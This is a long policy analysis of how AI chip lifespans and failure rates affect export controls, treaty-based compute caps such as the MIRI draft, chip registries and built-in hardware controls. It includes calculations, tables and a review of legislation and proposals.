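If the aim is to keep China behind, export controls get stronger over time, mostly because other countries keep buying chips and only slightly because existing chips fail. An 18-month ban that stopped all new supply would cut China's share of world computing power to about a quarter of its starting level. If China made half a million H100-equivalents a year, its share would instead fall to about a third of its starting level.

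Such a gap would also be slow to close after the ban ended, provided that the world total keeps growing at roughly its present rate. If China had no supply during the ban, it would have to buy about 7.5 million H100-equivalents to regain its old share, more than eight times what BIS approved in the first half-year of H200 licences.

The controls' weak point is that they depend on Washington withholding each new generation of chips. Selling China the H200 in 2026 gave up only part of the lead, because Blackwell was already in wide use elsewhere. Selling it the same number of Blackwell chips would provide more than twice as much computing power. A lead in chips also doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models, as the gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities suggests.

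### Denying a fixed capability

Decay does almost nothing to help a government that wants to stop China from ever training or running a certain kind of AI system. Most of the chips already in China will last for a decade, small domestic supplies can replace the ones that fail, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. A control with this aim has to take effect before China has enough chips, because it will weaken after that.

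The exception is computing power that China rents, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer in a day, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip. A government that cared only about denying a capability should therefore prefer Chinese companies to rent chips in friendly countries, under supervision, rather than own them. The November rule could allow that through its licences, but it could also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips that no foreign government can switch off. Chatham House favours limiting who may use frontier models and cloud services as well as who may buy chips. Those extra limits would help with American models and foreign data centres, but would do nothing about an open-weight model running on chips that China already owns.

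## Does decay make limits on compute easier to sustain?

Export controls become more effective over time mostly because the rest of the world keeps buying chips. A worldwide compute cap would restrict those purchases, so relative decay would slow or stop. The cap would have to rely on absolute decay, the loss of perhaps 2% of chips a year. How much that helps depends on what the cap limits.

### Four kinds of cap

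| What the cap limits | What decay does | Suitable unit |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | Makes the run take longer | FLOP |
| The capacity one holder may own | Opens room that the holder can refill | FLOP per second, plus memory |
| Yearly chip production | Determines where the world's stock levels off | FLOP per second added each year |
| All production (a complete halt) | Shrinks the stock every year | Only a definition of an AI chip |

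A cap on a training run limits its total operations, and a smaller cluster can reach the same total by running longer. Attrition therefore delays a forbidden run but doesn't prevent it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, warn of "task splitting", where a developer divides a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to cap the total operations a developer may use in a given period.

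Decay mostly adds record-keeping and inspection work under a cap on capacity. A company that may hold 100,000 H100-equivalents and loses 2,000 of them can buy 2,000 more, and an inspector has to check both the loss and the purchase.

A cap on yearly production leads to a stable stock, because losses grow with the stock until they equal the new supply:

final stock = yearly production / attrition rate

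If factories make 1 million H100-equivalents a year and 2% of the stock is lost annually, the stock settles at 50 million, about what the world should have at the end of 2026. A regulator trying to hold the stock at that level could miss badly by getting the attrition rate wrong. For example, officials might mistake a chip's six-year accounting life for its physical life and let factories "replace" a sixth of the stock, or 8.3 million H100-equivalents, every year. If only 2% of chips actually failed each year, the stock would reach 117 million after ten years and eventually level off above 400 million.

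Production caps are relatively easy to check. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting factories to confirm that they make no more than a permitted number of chips.

A complete halt is simpler still, because satellite images and electricity records can help show that a factory has shut down. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a halt as the fallback if monitoring of production fails. It is also the only one of the four caps that would force the world's stock of chips to shrink, though about 90% of the chips would probably still work after five years.

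### Counting chips rewards failure

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, the most chips a cap allows. Whenever one fails, the company replaces it with a B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast. The company's computing power grows even though the number of chips stays the same.

| Yearly loss | H100s left after ten years | Computing power after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 123% of the original |
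| 4% | 66% | 143% |
| 9% | 39% | 178% |

The more often chips fail, the faster this cap loosens. If the rules also let the company replace working chips, it could replace all its H100s at once and more than double its computing power.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents solves most of this problem. After ten years of 2% annual losses, the company would have lost about 18,000 H100s and could replace them with only 8,000 B200s. Memory needs its own limit, because a chip like the H20 can be slow at calculation but very good at running models.

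### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a cap. It is a complete draft treaty with commentary, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto. In the commentary, they accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

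The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. For models that already exist, it limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. These limits are deliberately low. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the 10^24 FLOP limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above it, though people could keep using those models.

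Countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. The limit on unmonitored capacity also covers memory, at 1,280 gigabytes per cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The capacity limit therefore makes the limit on training harder to break in secret.

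Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. The two governments could also limit yearly production to a level that allows "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications".

Scher and colleagues considered shutting down production and destroying existing chips. That would lengthen the *breakout time*, which is how long a country that abandoned the agreement would need to build a superintelligence. A country without chips or factories might need a decade or more just to build the infrastructure. But they decided that the extra time wasn't clearly worth the loss of useful AI services, since inspectors could monitor how owners used their chips. Letting countries own chips also gives them a reason to join. If monitoring production proved infeasible, the alternative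 would be to ban it.

This plan rightly puts little weight on attrition, but in one place it assumes that chips don't last long. Sales of chips between member countries would normally get approval, while sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both leading governments. The commentary justifies this difference partly by saying that the lifecycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years". That is probably wrong about their physical life, so a country could buy chips, leave the agreement and use most of them for a decade.

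As a separate safeguard against that, the draft requires a country to give twelve months' notice before leaving and to surrender or disable its large clusters during that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built weapons.

### Higher limits in other proposals

Proposals for a treaty limit predate the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was an early one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight more recent proposals and find that only four give numerical thresholds. Two of those four are *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

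| Proposal | Largest permitted run | Largest permitted capacity | Capacity in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | No fixed limit if monitored | 16 if unmonitored |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | about 100,000 |

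The two proposals with a limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. But in *A Narrow Path*, the limit on capacity matters more than the limit on run size. At 40% utilisation, the largest permitted cluster would take almost eight years to complete the largest permitted run. Under Aguirre's limits, this would take nine and a half months, so both limits would have some effect.

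Only the MIRI draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues include caps on chip production. Under the other six proposals, the world's stock of chips could keep growing even if every developer obeyed the limits on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling that could trigger closer scrutiny, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban at that level.

### What a frozen stock can still train

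A cluster of 100,000 H100s is about the size of Aguirre's capacity limit. Suppose it never receives another chip and runs at 40% utilisation. The time it needs for a training run of 10^26 FLOP is

10^26 / (100,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

If 4% of the chips fail each year, about 66,500 are left after ten years. The same run then takes 29.3 / 0.665, or about 44 days.

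| Yearly loss | Length of the run after five years | After ten years | Years until the run takes nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32 days | 36 days | 111 |
| 4% | 36 days | 44 days | 55 |
| 9% | 47 days | 75 days | 24 |
| 30% | 174 days | 2.8 years | 6 |

Attrition would enforce a limit on this run within a decade only if the rate were close to *GATE*'s exaggerated 30%. At the rates in the field data, it would only delay the developer slightly. Better software could cancel that delay, since raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would make up for ten years of 4% annual losses.

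The MIRI limit is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used by the run in this example. The full cluster could exceed it in about seven hours, and the chips still working after ten years could do so in under eleven. For attrition to prevent such a run, the cluster would have to shrink to about 100 working H100s, and even then it could reach the limit in nine months. Shrinking that far would take about 170 years at a constant loss of 4% a year.

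If many chips wore out together, these runs would take longer, but negotiators couldn't count on that, because nobody knows when it would happen.

### Where decay helps

A halt on production has a political advantage over most rules, which weaken when governments stop paying attention to them. Under a halt, the stock of hardware would keep shrinking slowly even if governments did nothing, and to reverse that they would have to restart factories, which outsiders would probably notice. The halt would also give governments a reason to keep negotiating, because the AI services they still allowed would eventually run out of hardware.

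Attrition also shrinks hidden stocks of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. After that, a secret stock can't grow. A violator who hid 10,000 H100s and lost 2% of them each year would have about 8,200 after ten years and no legal way to replace the rest.

But a violator can act long before those losses matter. Ten thousand H100s could exceed the MIRI limit in three days and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months. Decay gives substantial protection only against someone who hides chips for decades before using them.

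The decay of chip factories may do more to sustain limits on compute than the decay of chips. If production stopped completely, engineers would move to other work and specialised suppliers would close or change their products. A country that later broke the agreement would have to rebuild this workforce and supply chain before it could expand its stock of chips. Barnett and Scher list dismantling the supply chain as a possible way to lengthen breakout time. How long rebuilding would take is uncertain, partly because many of the same factories could stay open making chips for phones.

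### Where it causes trouble

Whenever a chip fails, its owner can argue for a new one. A hospital running a permitted diagnostic model on a shrinking cluster would have a reasonable case, and so would thousands of other users. A government would struggle to keep refusing them all, but granting their requests would keep the chip industry in business.

Replacing lost chips would take very little production. If a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents lost 2% a year, factories would need to make 1 million a year to maintain it. They are adding roughly 30 million in 2026. A treaty that allowed only replacement would therefore need about 3% of current output, and someone would have to decide what to do with the remaining capacity.

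If the factories stayed ready, the agreement's effects would disappear soon after it ended. A complete ten-year halt would remove about 9 million H100-equivalents from a stock of 50 million, and factories could replace them in less than four months at the 2026 rate of production. Developers could also immediately use any algorithmic improvements from those ten years in large training runs. If efficiency had improved by 20% a year, the surviving chips alone would have about five times the effective capacity of the original stock.

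Hoarding before the agreement starts could also outweigh years of attrition. The world's stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 8% a month. At 2% a year, attrition would take almost four years to remove one month's growth. Buyers who expected a freeze would have a strong reason to speed up their orders, especially if the agreement let them keep whatever they owned on the day it took effect.

One way to discourage companies from stockpiling chips during negotiations is to base each holder's allowance on what it owned before the talks became public. Chips it bought later would have to be stored or scrapped. Companies would certainly object, and some records might be poor, but without this rule every month of talks would raise the level at which the stock froze.

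For the first decade or so, these problems would probably outweigh the help from decay, since one delay or generous exemption can offset several years of attrition.

### Thresholds that have to fall

Like the export thresholds, a fixed limit on training becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the limits in the MIRI draft would have to fall at the same rate to keep their effect.

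| Years after the start | Ban on training above | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 FLOP | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 FLOP | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 FLOP | 0.6 H100s |
| 5 | 4.1×10^21 FLOP | 0.07 H100s |

After five years, a good gaming card would exceed the limit on unmonitored hardware. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. If research restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 20% a year, the limit would still be about 6 H100s after five years and 2.6 after ten.

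*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because many past innovations needed little computation. Those needs are growing, though. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and caps near that level might slow progress. Attrition in a large frozen stock wouldn't have the same effect, because 100,000 H100s could equip 100 projects of that size today and still equip 66 after ten years of 4% annual losses.

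Revising the thresholds takes judgement as well as calculation. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the limit when a new model matches earlier performance with less computation. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both leading governments approved it. Formal review conferences would take place every three years, and at the recent pace efficiency could improve 27-fold between them. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, alone cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold.

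The MIRI limits would affect few ordinary users at first, since hobbyists rarely own 16 H100s and companies could still use their chips remotely after moving them to a monitored site. Each reduction in the limits would affect more people, starting with university laboratories and small companies. A halt in chip production would also make AI services scarcer and more expensive. Better algorithms and more efficient chips would normally offset some of this, but MIRI's draft restricts research on both. It exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and allows special permission for uses such as self-driving cars.

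### What a cap would need

A workable cap has to let owners replace failed chips without letting their total computing power grow. The simplest rule bases each year's quota on the previous year's confirmed losses, measured in H100-equivalents:

quota = confirmed losses − planned reduction

If the world lost 1 million H100-equivalents from a stock of 50 million and the parties wanted the total to fall by 1%, they would allow 500,000 new ones. They wouldn't need to forecast attrition. Memory would need a similar quota.

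The quota can't be negative, so this rule can't shrink the stock faster than chips fail. To offset even a 20% yearly gain in efficiency, the stock would have to shrink by about 17% a year, and owners would have to scrap a lot of working hardware. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent. It limited warships by displacement and required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships. The parties also exchanged inventories and agreed to notify each other when they replaced a ship.

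Inspectors would have to see the dead chips. Otherwise, an owner of 100,000 H100s that loses 2% a year could report losses of 4% and receive 4,000 replacements in the first year for 2,000 dead chips. If it kept doing this and hid the extra chips, it would have almost 10,000 secret H100s after five years. The MIRI draft addresses this by counting broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. It also forbids owners to salvage parts without permission. Supervised salvage would make sense, because parts from dead machines can keep others running and reduce demand for new chips.

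The limits on training need scheduled reviews at least once a year, with emergency powers for sudden advances. The agreement should limit factory capacity as well as yearly output. Otherwise its members could obey the quota while keeping enough machinery ready to rebuild a large stock of chips within months.

Replacement chips could eventually be less dangerous than the ones they replace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that would run finished models well but be too inefficient to train new ones. Developing and testing them would take at least two years, and mass production would take longer. Governments that wanted to allow only such replacements would have to start developing them well before an agreement took effect, or leave failed chips unreplaced until the new ones were ready.

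## Does chip turnover help or hurt registries and built-in controls?

An inspector enforcing a quota on replacement chips would need a chip registry to check owners' claims about their losses. The steady arrival of new hardware makes a registry easier to fill, but every repair, resale and failure makes it harder to keep accurate.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and detailed registry design. Its records start at the factory, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Other firms then cut up and package the silicon wafers, and if any go missing, the last holder is responsible.

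| Stage | What the registry records |
|---|---|
| Factory | The chip's permanent identity number and model |
| Packaging and shipping | Each company that handles it |
| First sale | Its owner and preferably its site |
| Use | Inspections, repairs and moves |
| Resale | The new owner and site |
| Scrapping | Proof of destruction |

Inspectors would check the entries by asking to see random samples of chips. If 1,000 of a company's 100,000 registered chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one missing chip.

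*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last paper in a series on built-in chip controls, proposes also registering data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, has a global supply registry, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

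### What built-in controls add

A registry lists who should have each chip. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into a chip that let outsiders verify or limit how or where someone uses it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses four kinds: reports on what a chip has computed, checks on which chips are connected, location checks, and licences without which a chip won't run.

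Location checks are the simplest. A server at a known site sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more cautiously describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial", and predicts that the checks will produce leads for physical inspections rather than replace them.

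A licence would go further by requiring the chip to get fresh permission from an authority periodically. Without that permission, the chip might fall to 1% of its normal speed. The seller's government could then make a chip sold abroad nearly useless by not renewing its licence, which would give export controls a power that physical decay doesn't. But licensing needs years of research, and Ansari thinks many countries would refuse to depend on hardware that a foreign government can switch off.

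The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts the AI chip and a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor monitors the data going in and out, and can prove that the owner followed a rule or block work that breaks it. Aarne and Petrie think these chips would still need a registry at first, partly because nobody can yet assume the enclosure is perfect and because older chips won't have the enclosure.

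### What exists and what is law

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export records kept by chip sellers | Law |
| Nvidia's location software | In use, with a wider requirement announced |
| Location or inventory checks on exported American chips | A bill before Congress |
| A registry from factory to scrapping | Proposed |
| Metering or licensing built into the chip | Proposed, with research still to do |

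Ansari rates registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The United States briefly required cloud companies to report very large clusters, under a 2023 executive order that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. The order's threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, so it left out almost everything a registry would cover.

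Nvidia already offers location software called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies specialising in AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines server data with communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is about 0.5% of the accelerators that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

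Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date, and that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to identify a country but not a building. It may not be enough to identify the country near a border, since Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart.

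The Chip Security Act is the main location-verification bill. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose periodic site audits as the mechanism, and that owners can prepare for an audit if they know when it's coming. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Random inspections would easily fix the problem.

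The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account. Nvidia put nothing in writing, though its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes the account easier to believe.

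The bill is likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate's defence committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by October. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the chip measures. Faisal reports that the combined text could come out within days and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

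Even then, the United States wouldn't have a full registry. The March text covers chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It leaves out chips that stay in the United States, which had about three quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large clusters. It would apparently also leave out old chips abroad that nobody moves, though reselling one could bring it under the rule.

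### How quickly new chips fill a registry

Suppose that a registry opens today and covers only chips made from now on. If the existing stock is S and owners lose a share *a* of their chips each year, then S × (1 − a)^t unregistered computing power is left after t years. If the total stock meanwhile grows by a factor G each year, it reaches S × G^t. The share on the register is therefore

coverage = 1 − ((1 − a) / G)^t

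| What happens to the world's stock | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5 times a year, no failures | 60% | 84% | 94% | 99% |
| Grows 1.5 times a year, 2% lost | 35% | 57% | 72% | 88% |
| Stays constant, 9% lost and replaced | 9% | 17% | 25% | 38% |
| Stays constant, 2% lost and replaced | 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Shrinks, no new chips at all | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

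At today's growth rate, a registry of only new chips could cover most of the world's computing power within a year. Chip failures contribute almost nothing to this. If 2% of existing chips failed, the share covered after one year would rise from 60% to 61%.

Under a cap on the world's stock, new chips would only replace lost ones, which is slow because chips last so long. At the best guess of 2% losses a year, a registry that records only new deliveries would need 114 years to reach 90% coverage. Under a complete halt on new chips, it would stay empty. Governments that want both a cap and a registry therefore need another way to find existing chips.

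Owners might replace working chips as well as dead ones, if a cap allowed it. Replacing a sixth of the stock each year would bring coverage to 42% after three years. But this only works if owners scrap the old chips. If they sell them, the unregistered chips stay in use and the total number of chips rises.

### Why 94% can mislead

The next table shows the world's stock of AI chips over three years, assuming that a registry for new chips opens at the end of 2026 and that the stock is then 50 million H100-equivalents.

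| Scenario | Total stock | Share registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5 times a year, 2% lost | 781 million | 94% | 47 million |
| Constant stock, 9% lost and replaced | 50 million | 25% | 38 million |
| Constant stock, 2% lost and replaced | 50 million | 6% | 47 million |
| Complete halt, 2% lost | 47 million | 0% | 47 million |

The first and last rows both have 47 million unregistered H100-equivalents, even though coverage is 94% in the first and zero in the last. The second row has the fewest unregistered chips, despite coverage of only 25%, because it has the most assumed failures. Growth adds registered chips but does not reduce the number of unregistered ones.

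The percentage is still useful if regulators mainly want to watch the companies with the largest training runs, because those companies will need new chips and nearly all of their computing power will soon be on the register. Aarne and Petrie argue that governing the moving frontier is probably enough, because whoever has the most computing power will keep having the most capable models and can use them to build defences against weaker ones.

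That argument depends on defenders keeping up. It is also of little help to a treaty that bans a fixed capability, because 47 million H100-equivalents could fill 470 clusters of 100,000, each able to repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months.

### The smallest run that inspectors can rule out

Most of those 47 million would sit in the data centres of well-known companies. For verification, the total matters less than how many unregistered chips one owner could gather without inspectors finding out.

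Shavit's scheme is meant to let inspectors prove that nobody has broken a rule on training. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, and the developer keeps a full record of the run. Inspectors then sample chips from the registry and check that the snapshots match the records. An unregistered chip never enters the sample, so its owner could train on it and inspectors would have nothing to compare.

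In Shavit's account, old chips and less efficient hardware, such as gaming cards, therefore set a lower bound on the size of training run the system can reliably detect. He gives no number, but we can calculate one using the earlier formula for training time. An H100 running for nine months at 40% of its rated speed performs about 9.4×10^21 FLOP.

| Unregistered H100s in one owner's hands | Largest run that inspectors couldn't rule out |
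|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4×10^23 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 9.4×10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 9.4×10^25 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 9.4×10^26 FLOP |

To verify the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a registry would have to be thorough enough that no owner could keep much more than 1,000 H100s off it. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs as small as a tenth of that size, so it would need a registry about ten times as thorough.

Old chips' share of computing power falls as newer ones improve, so Shavit was right in that sense to expect them to matter less over time. But the table's bound on the size of the training run they could complete hardly changes. With 2% losses, 10,000 unregistered H100s could still complete a run of 7.7×10^25 FLOP ten years later. Better algorithms would also let those chips train more capable models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years the 10,000 H100s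 could train a model that would take about 250,000 H100s today, even after allowing for failures.

### What a year's delay costs

Shavit argued for starting early because each safeguard applies only to chips made after it exists. Sales since then support his argument: companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips when he wrote his paper, and about 20 million by late 2025.

| Registry opens at the start of | Unregistered at opening | Share registered three years later |
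|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50 million H100-equivalents | 94% |
| 2028 | 125 million | 94% |
| 2029 | 313 million | 94% |

Coverage three years after opening is the same in every row, so that percentage doesn't show the effect of delay. Each year of delay multiplies the unregistered stock by 2.5, and losses of 2% a year would take 45 years to reverse one such increase. The Chip Security Act's one-year deadline has a similar effect. If exports grow as fast as the world total, 60% of the computing power outside the United States on the day of the deadline will have arrived during the year of waiting.

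Delay matters more for controls that require new circuits. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the new chips would then need another four years to spread widely enough. Even if growth in the world's stock slowed to 1.5 times a year, 90 to 250 million H100-equivalents without the controls would exist before the first controlled chip went on sale. Four years for spreading seems reasonable, since reaching 90% coverage would take about that long if the stock grew 1.7 times a year. Under a cap, it would take decades.

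O'Gara and colleagues conclude that research on these mechanisms has to start before a government needs them, so that developers and governments have tools ready and can later choose whether to use them. Starting early seems right for research, which is cheap compared with the chips. Putting unfinished controls into millions of chips is harder to justify, because a flaw in the circuits would last as long as the hardware.

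Software largely avoids this problem, because a chipmaker can update chips that customers already have. The H100 already contains a secret key and a protected area that could support location checks, and Nvidia sold few data-centre chips before adding such features compared with the number it has sold since. A government that wants to act quickly would therefore do better to start with location software than to wait for flexHEGs.

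### A census of existing chips

The fastest way to register old chips is through a census, which Aarne and Petrie propose basing on chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registries. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips, house them in large data centres and already have to keep records for export controls.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could use public data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Under a cap, a registry that covered only replacement chips would need about 16 years to reach 78% if 9% of chips failed annually, and 74 years if 2% did. A census of existing chips could reach that share in months, and officials with access to private sales records should be able to trace more chips than outside researchers can.

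Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a cluster would reach it only if one owner held every missing chip.

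Chips can also be hard to locate even when their owners are known. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it was looking only for the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can mostly find sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A census would therefore need inspections as well as paperwork, and would still miss some chips.

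A census of AI chips is easier now because most of the chips are new. Sales records name the first buyer, who in most cases still has them. If governments wait until growth has stopped and the chips are several years old, more of the records will no longer show who has the chips.

Aarne and Petrie would set the threshold for registration fairly low, because registering a chip is a small burden and officials could later add stricter rules for chips that turn out to be more dangerous than expected. They would probably exempt gaming cards, which are too widely scattered to recall.

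### Recall, retrofit and buy-back

Listing old chips in a census doesn't give them new features. Aarne and Petrie hope owners could send some of them back to be retrofitted with flexHEG protection, but Shavit warns that many old chips may be impossible to retrofit and that governments may not be able to find some of them.

A recall would be a large industrial project. If workshops could retrofit 10,000 chips a day, retrofitting 20 million would take five and a half years. An owner whose H100 was away for two weeks would lose about $900 in rental income at October's prices. But the recall could start with the newest chips, which have the most computing power and the longest life ahead of them.

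Chips that can't be retrofitted could be moved to monitored sites, where inspectors can watch the building, power supply and network. Koopmanschap and Barten think such external checks might work for chips with no security features of their own, though they call this an open question.

A government could also buy old chips and destroy them. This would be expensive for the computing power it removed, because old chips have held their value well. A used A100 costs around $10,000 and is about a third as fast as an H100, so removing one H100-equivalent would cost about $32,000, close to the price of a new H100 when it launched. Large purchases would push the price up further. The government would also have to test the chips it bought, or owners would sell it their broken ones.

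It might work better for a government to offer owners one registered B200 in exchange for seven A100s. Seven A100s have about the same total speed as one B200, so the exchange wouldn't raise the world's computing power as long as the government destroyed the old chips. An owner short of electricity would have a good reason to accept, because the seven A100s and their share of the servers draw about 5.7 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 for the B200. Seven used A100s are also worth about as much as one new Blackwell chip. The exchange rate would have to account for memory as well as speed.

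### Dead chips and repaired ones

If a registry covered 20 million chips and 2% failed each year, about 1,100 would fail every day. The registry would need an entry for each failure and proof that it happened. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Shavit would let inspectors open an investigation when one owner reports losing a large number of chips.

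Inspectors would currently struggle to tell whether an owner had reported an unusually large number of chip failures. The plausible range for annual failures is 0.5 to 5%, so an owner of 100,000 chips could report anything from 500 to 5,000 failures in a year without seeming dishonest. A registry would narrow that range within a few years by counting failures across many owners. If the true rate were 2% and failures were independent, an honest owner would nearly always report between 1,900 and 2,100. A shared defect could push the number much higher, but it would also appear in other owners' reports.

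Repairs are more common than permanent failures and easier to record incorrectly. Most repairs happen in place and need no registry entry. But technicians also move chips between servers and send some back to the manufacturer, so a registry that lists servers, or racks of 72 chips, would soon be out of date. It should instead track each chip by its identity number.

Small registry errors add up. If 1% of the entries for 20 million chips went wrong each year and nobody corrected them, almost a million would be wrong after five years, about the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced after a thorough search. Honest mistakes also make dishonesty harder to detect. If 0.5% of an owner's entries are wrong through carelessness, a sample of 300 chips will contain at least one mismatch 78% of the time, and inspectors will have to investigate each mismatch before they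 can suspect dishonesty.

### Used chips and smaller owners

Resales are the hardest transfers to record because they can move chips from a few large companies to many small ones. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as together they own only a small fraction of all chips. That makes sense for new chips, but the fraction could grow as used chips become cheaper.

More owners mean more places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, each with enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If chips spread from the first group to the second, inspectors would have at least seven times as many sites to visit, and each visit would cover far fewer chips.

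This hasn't happened on a large scale so far, because high rents and scarce replacements have given large owners reasons to keep their chips. The risk will grow if rents fall and the big clouds start selling the tens of millions of chips they have bought since 2023.

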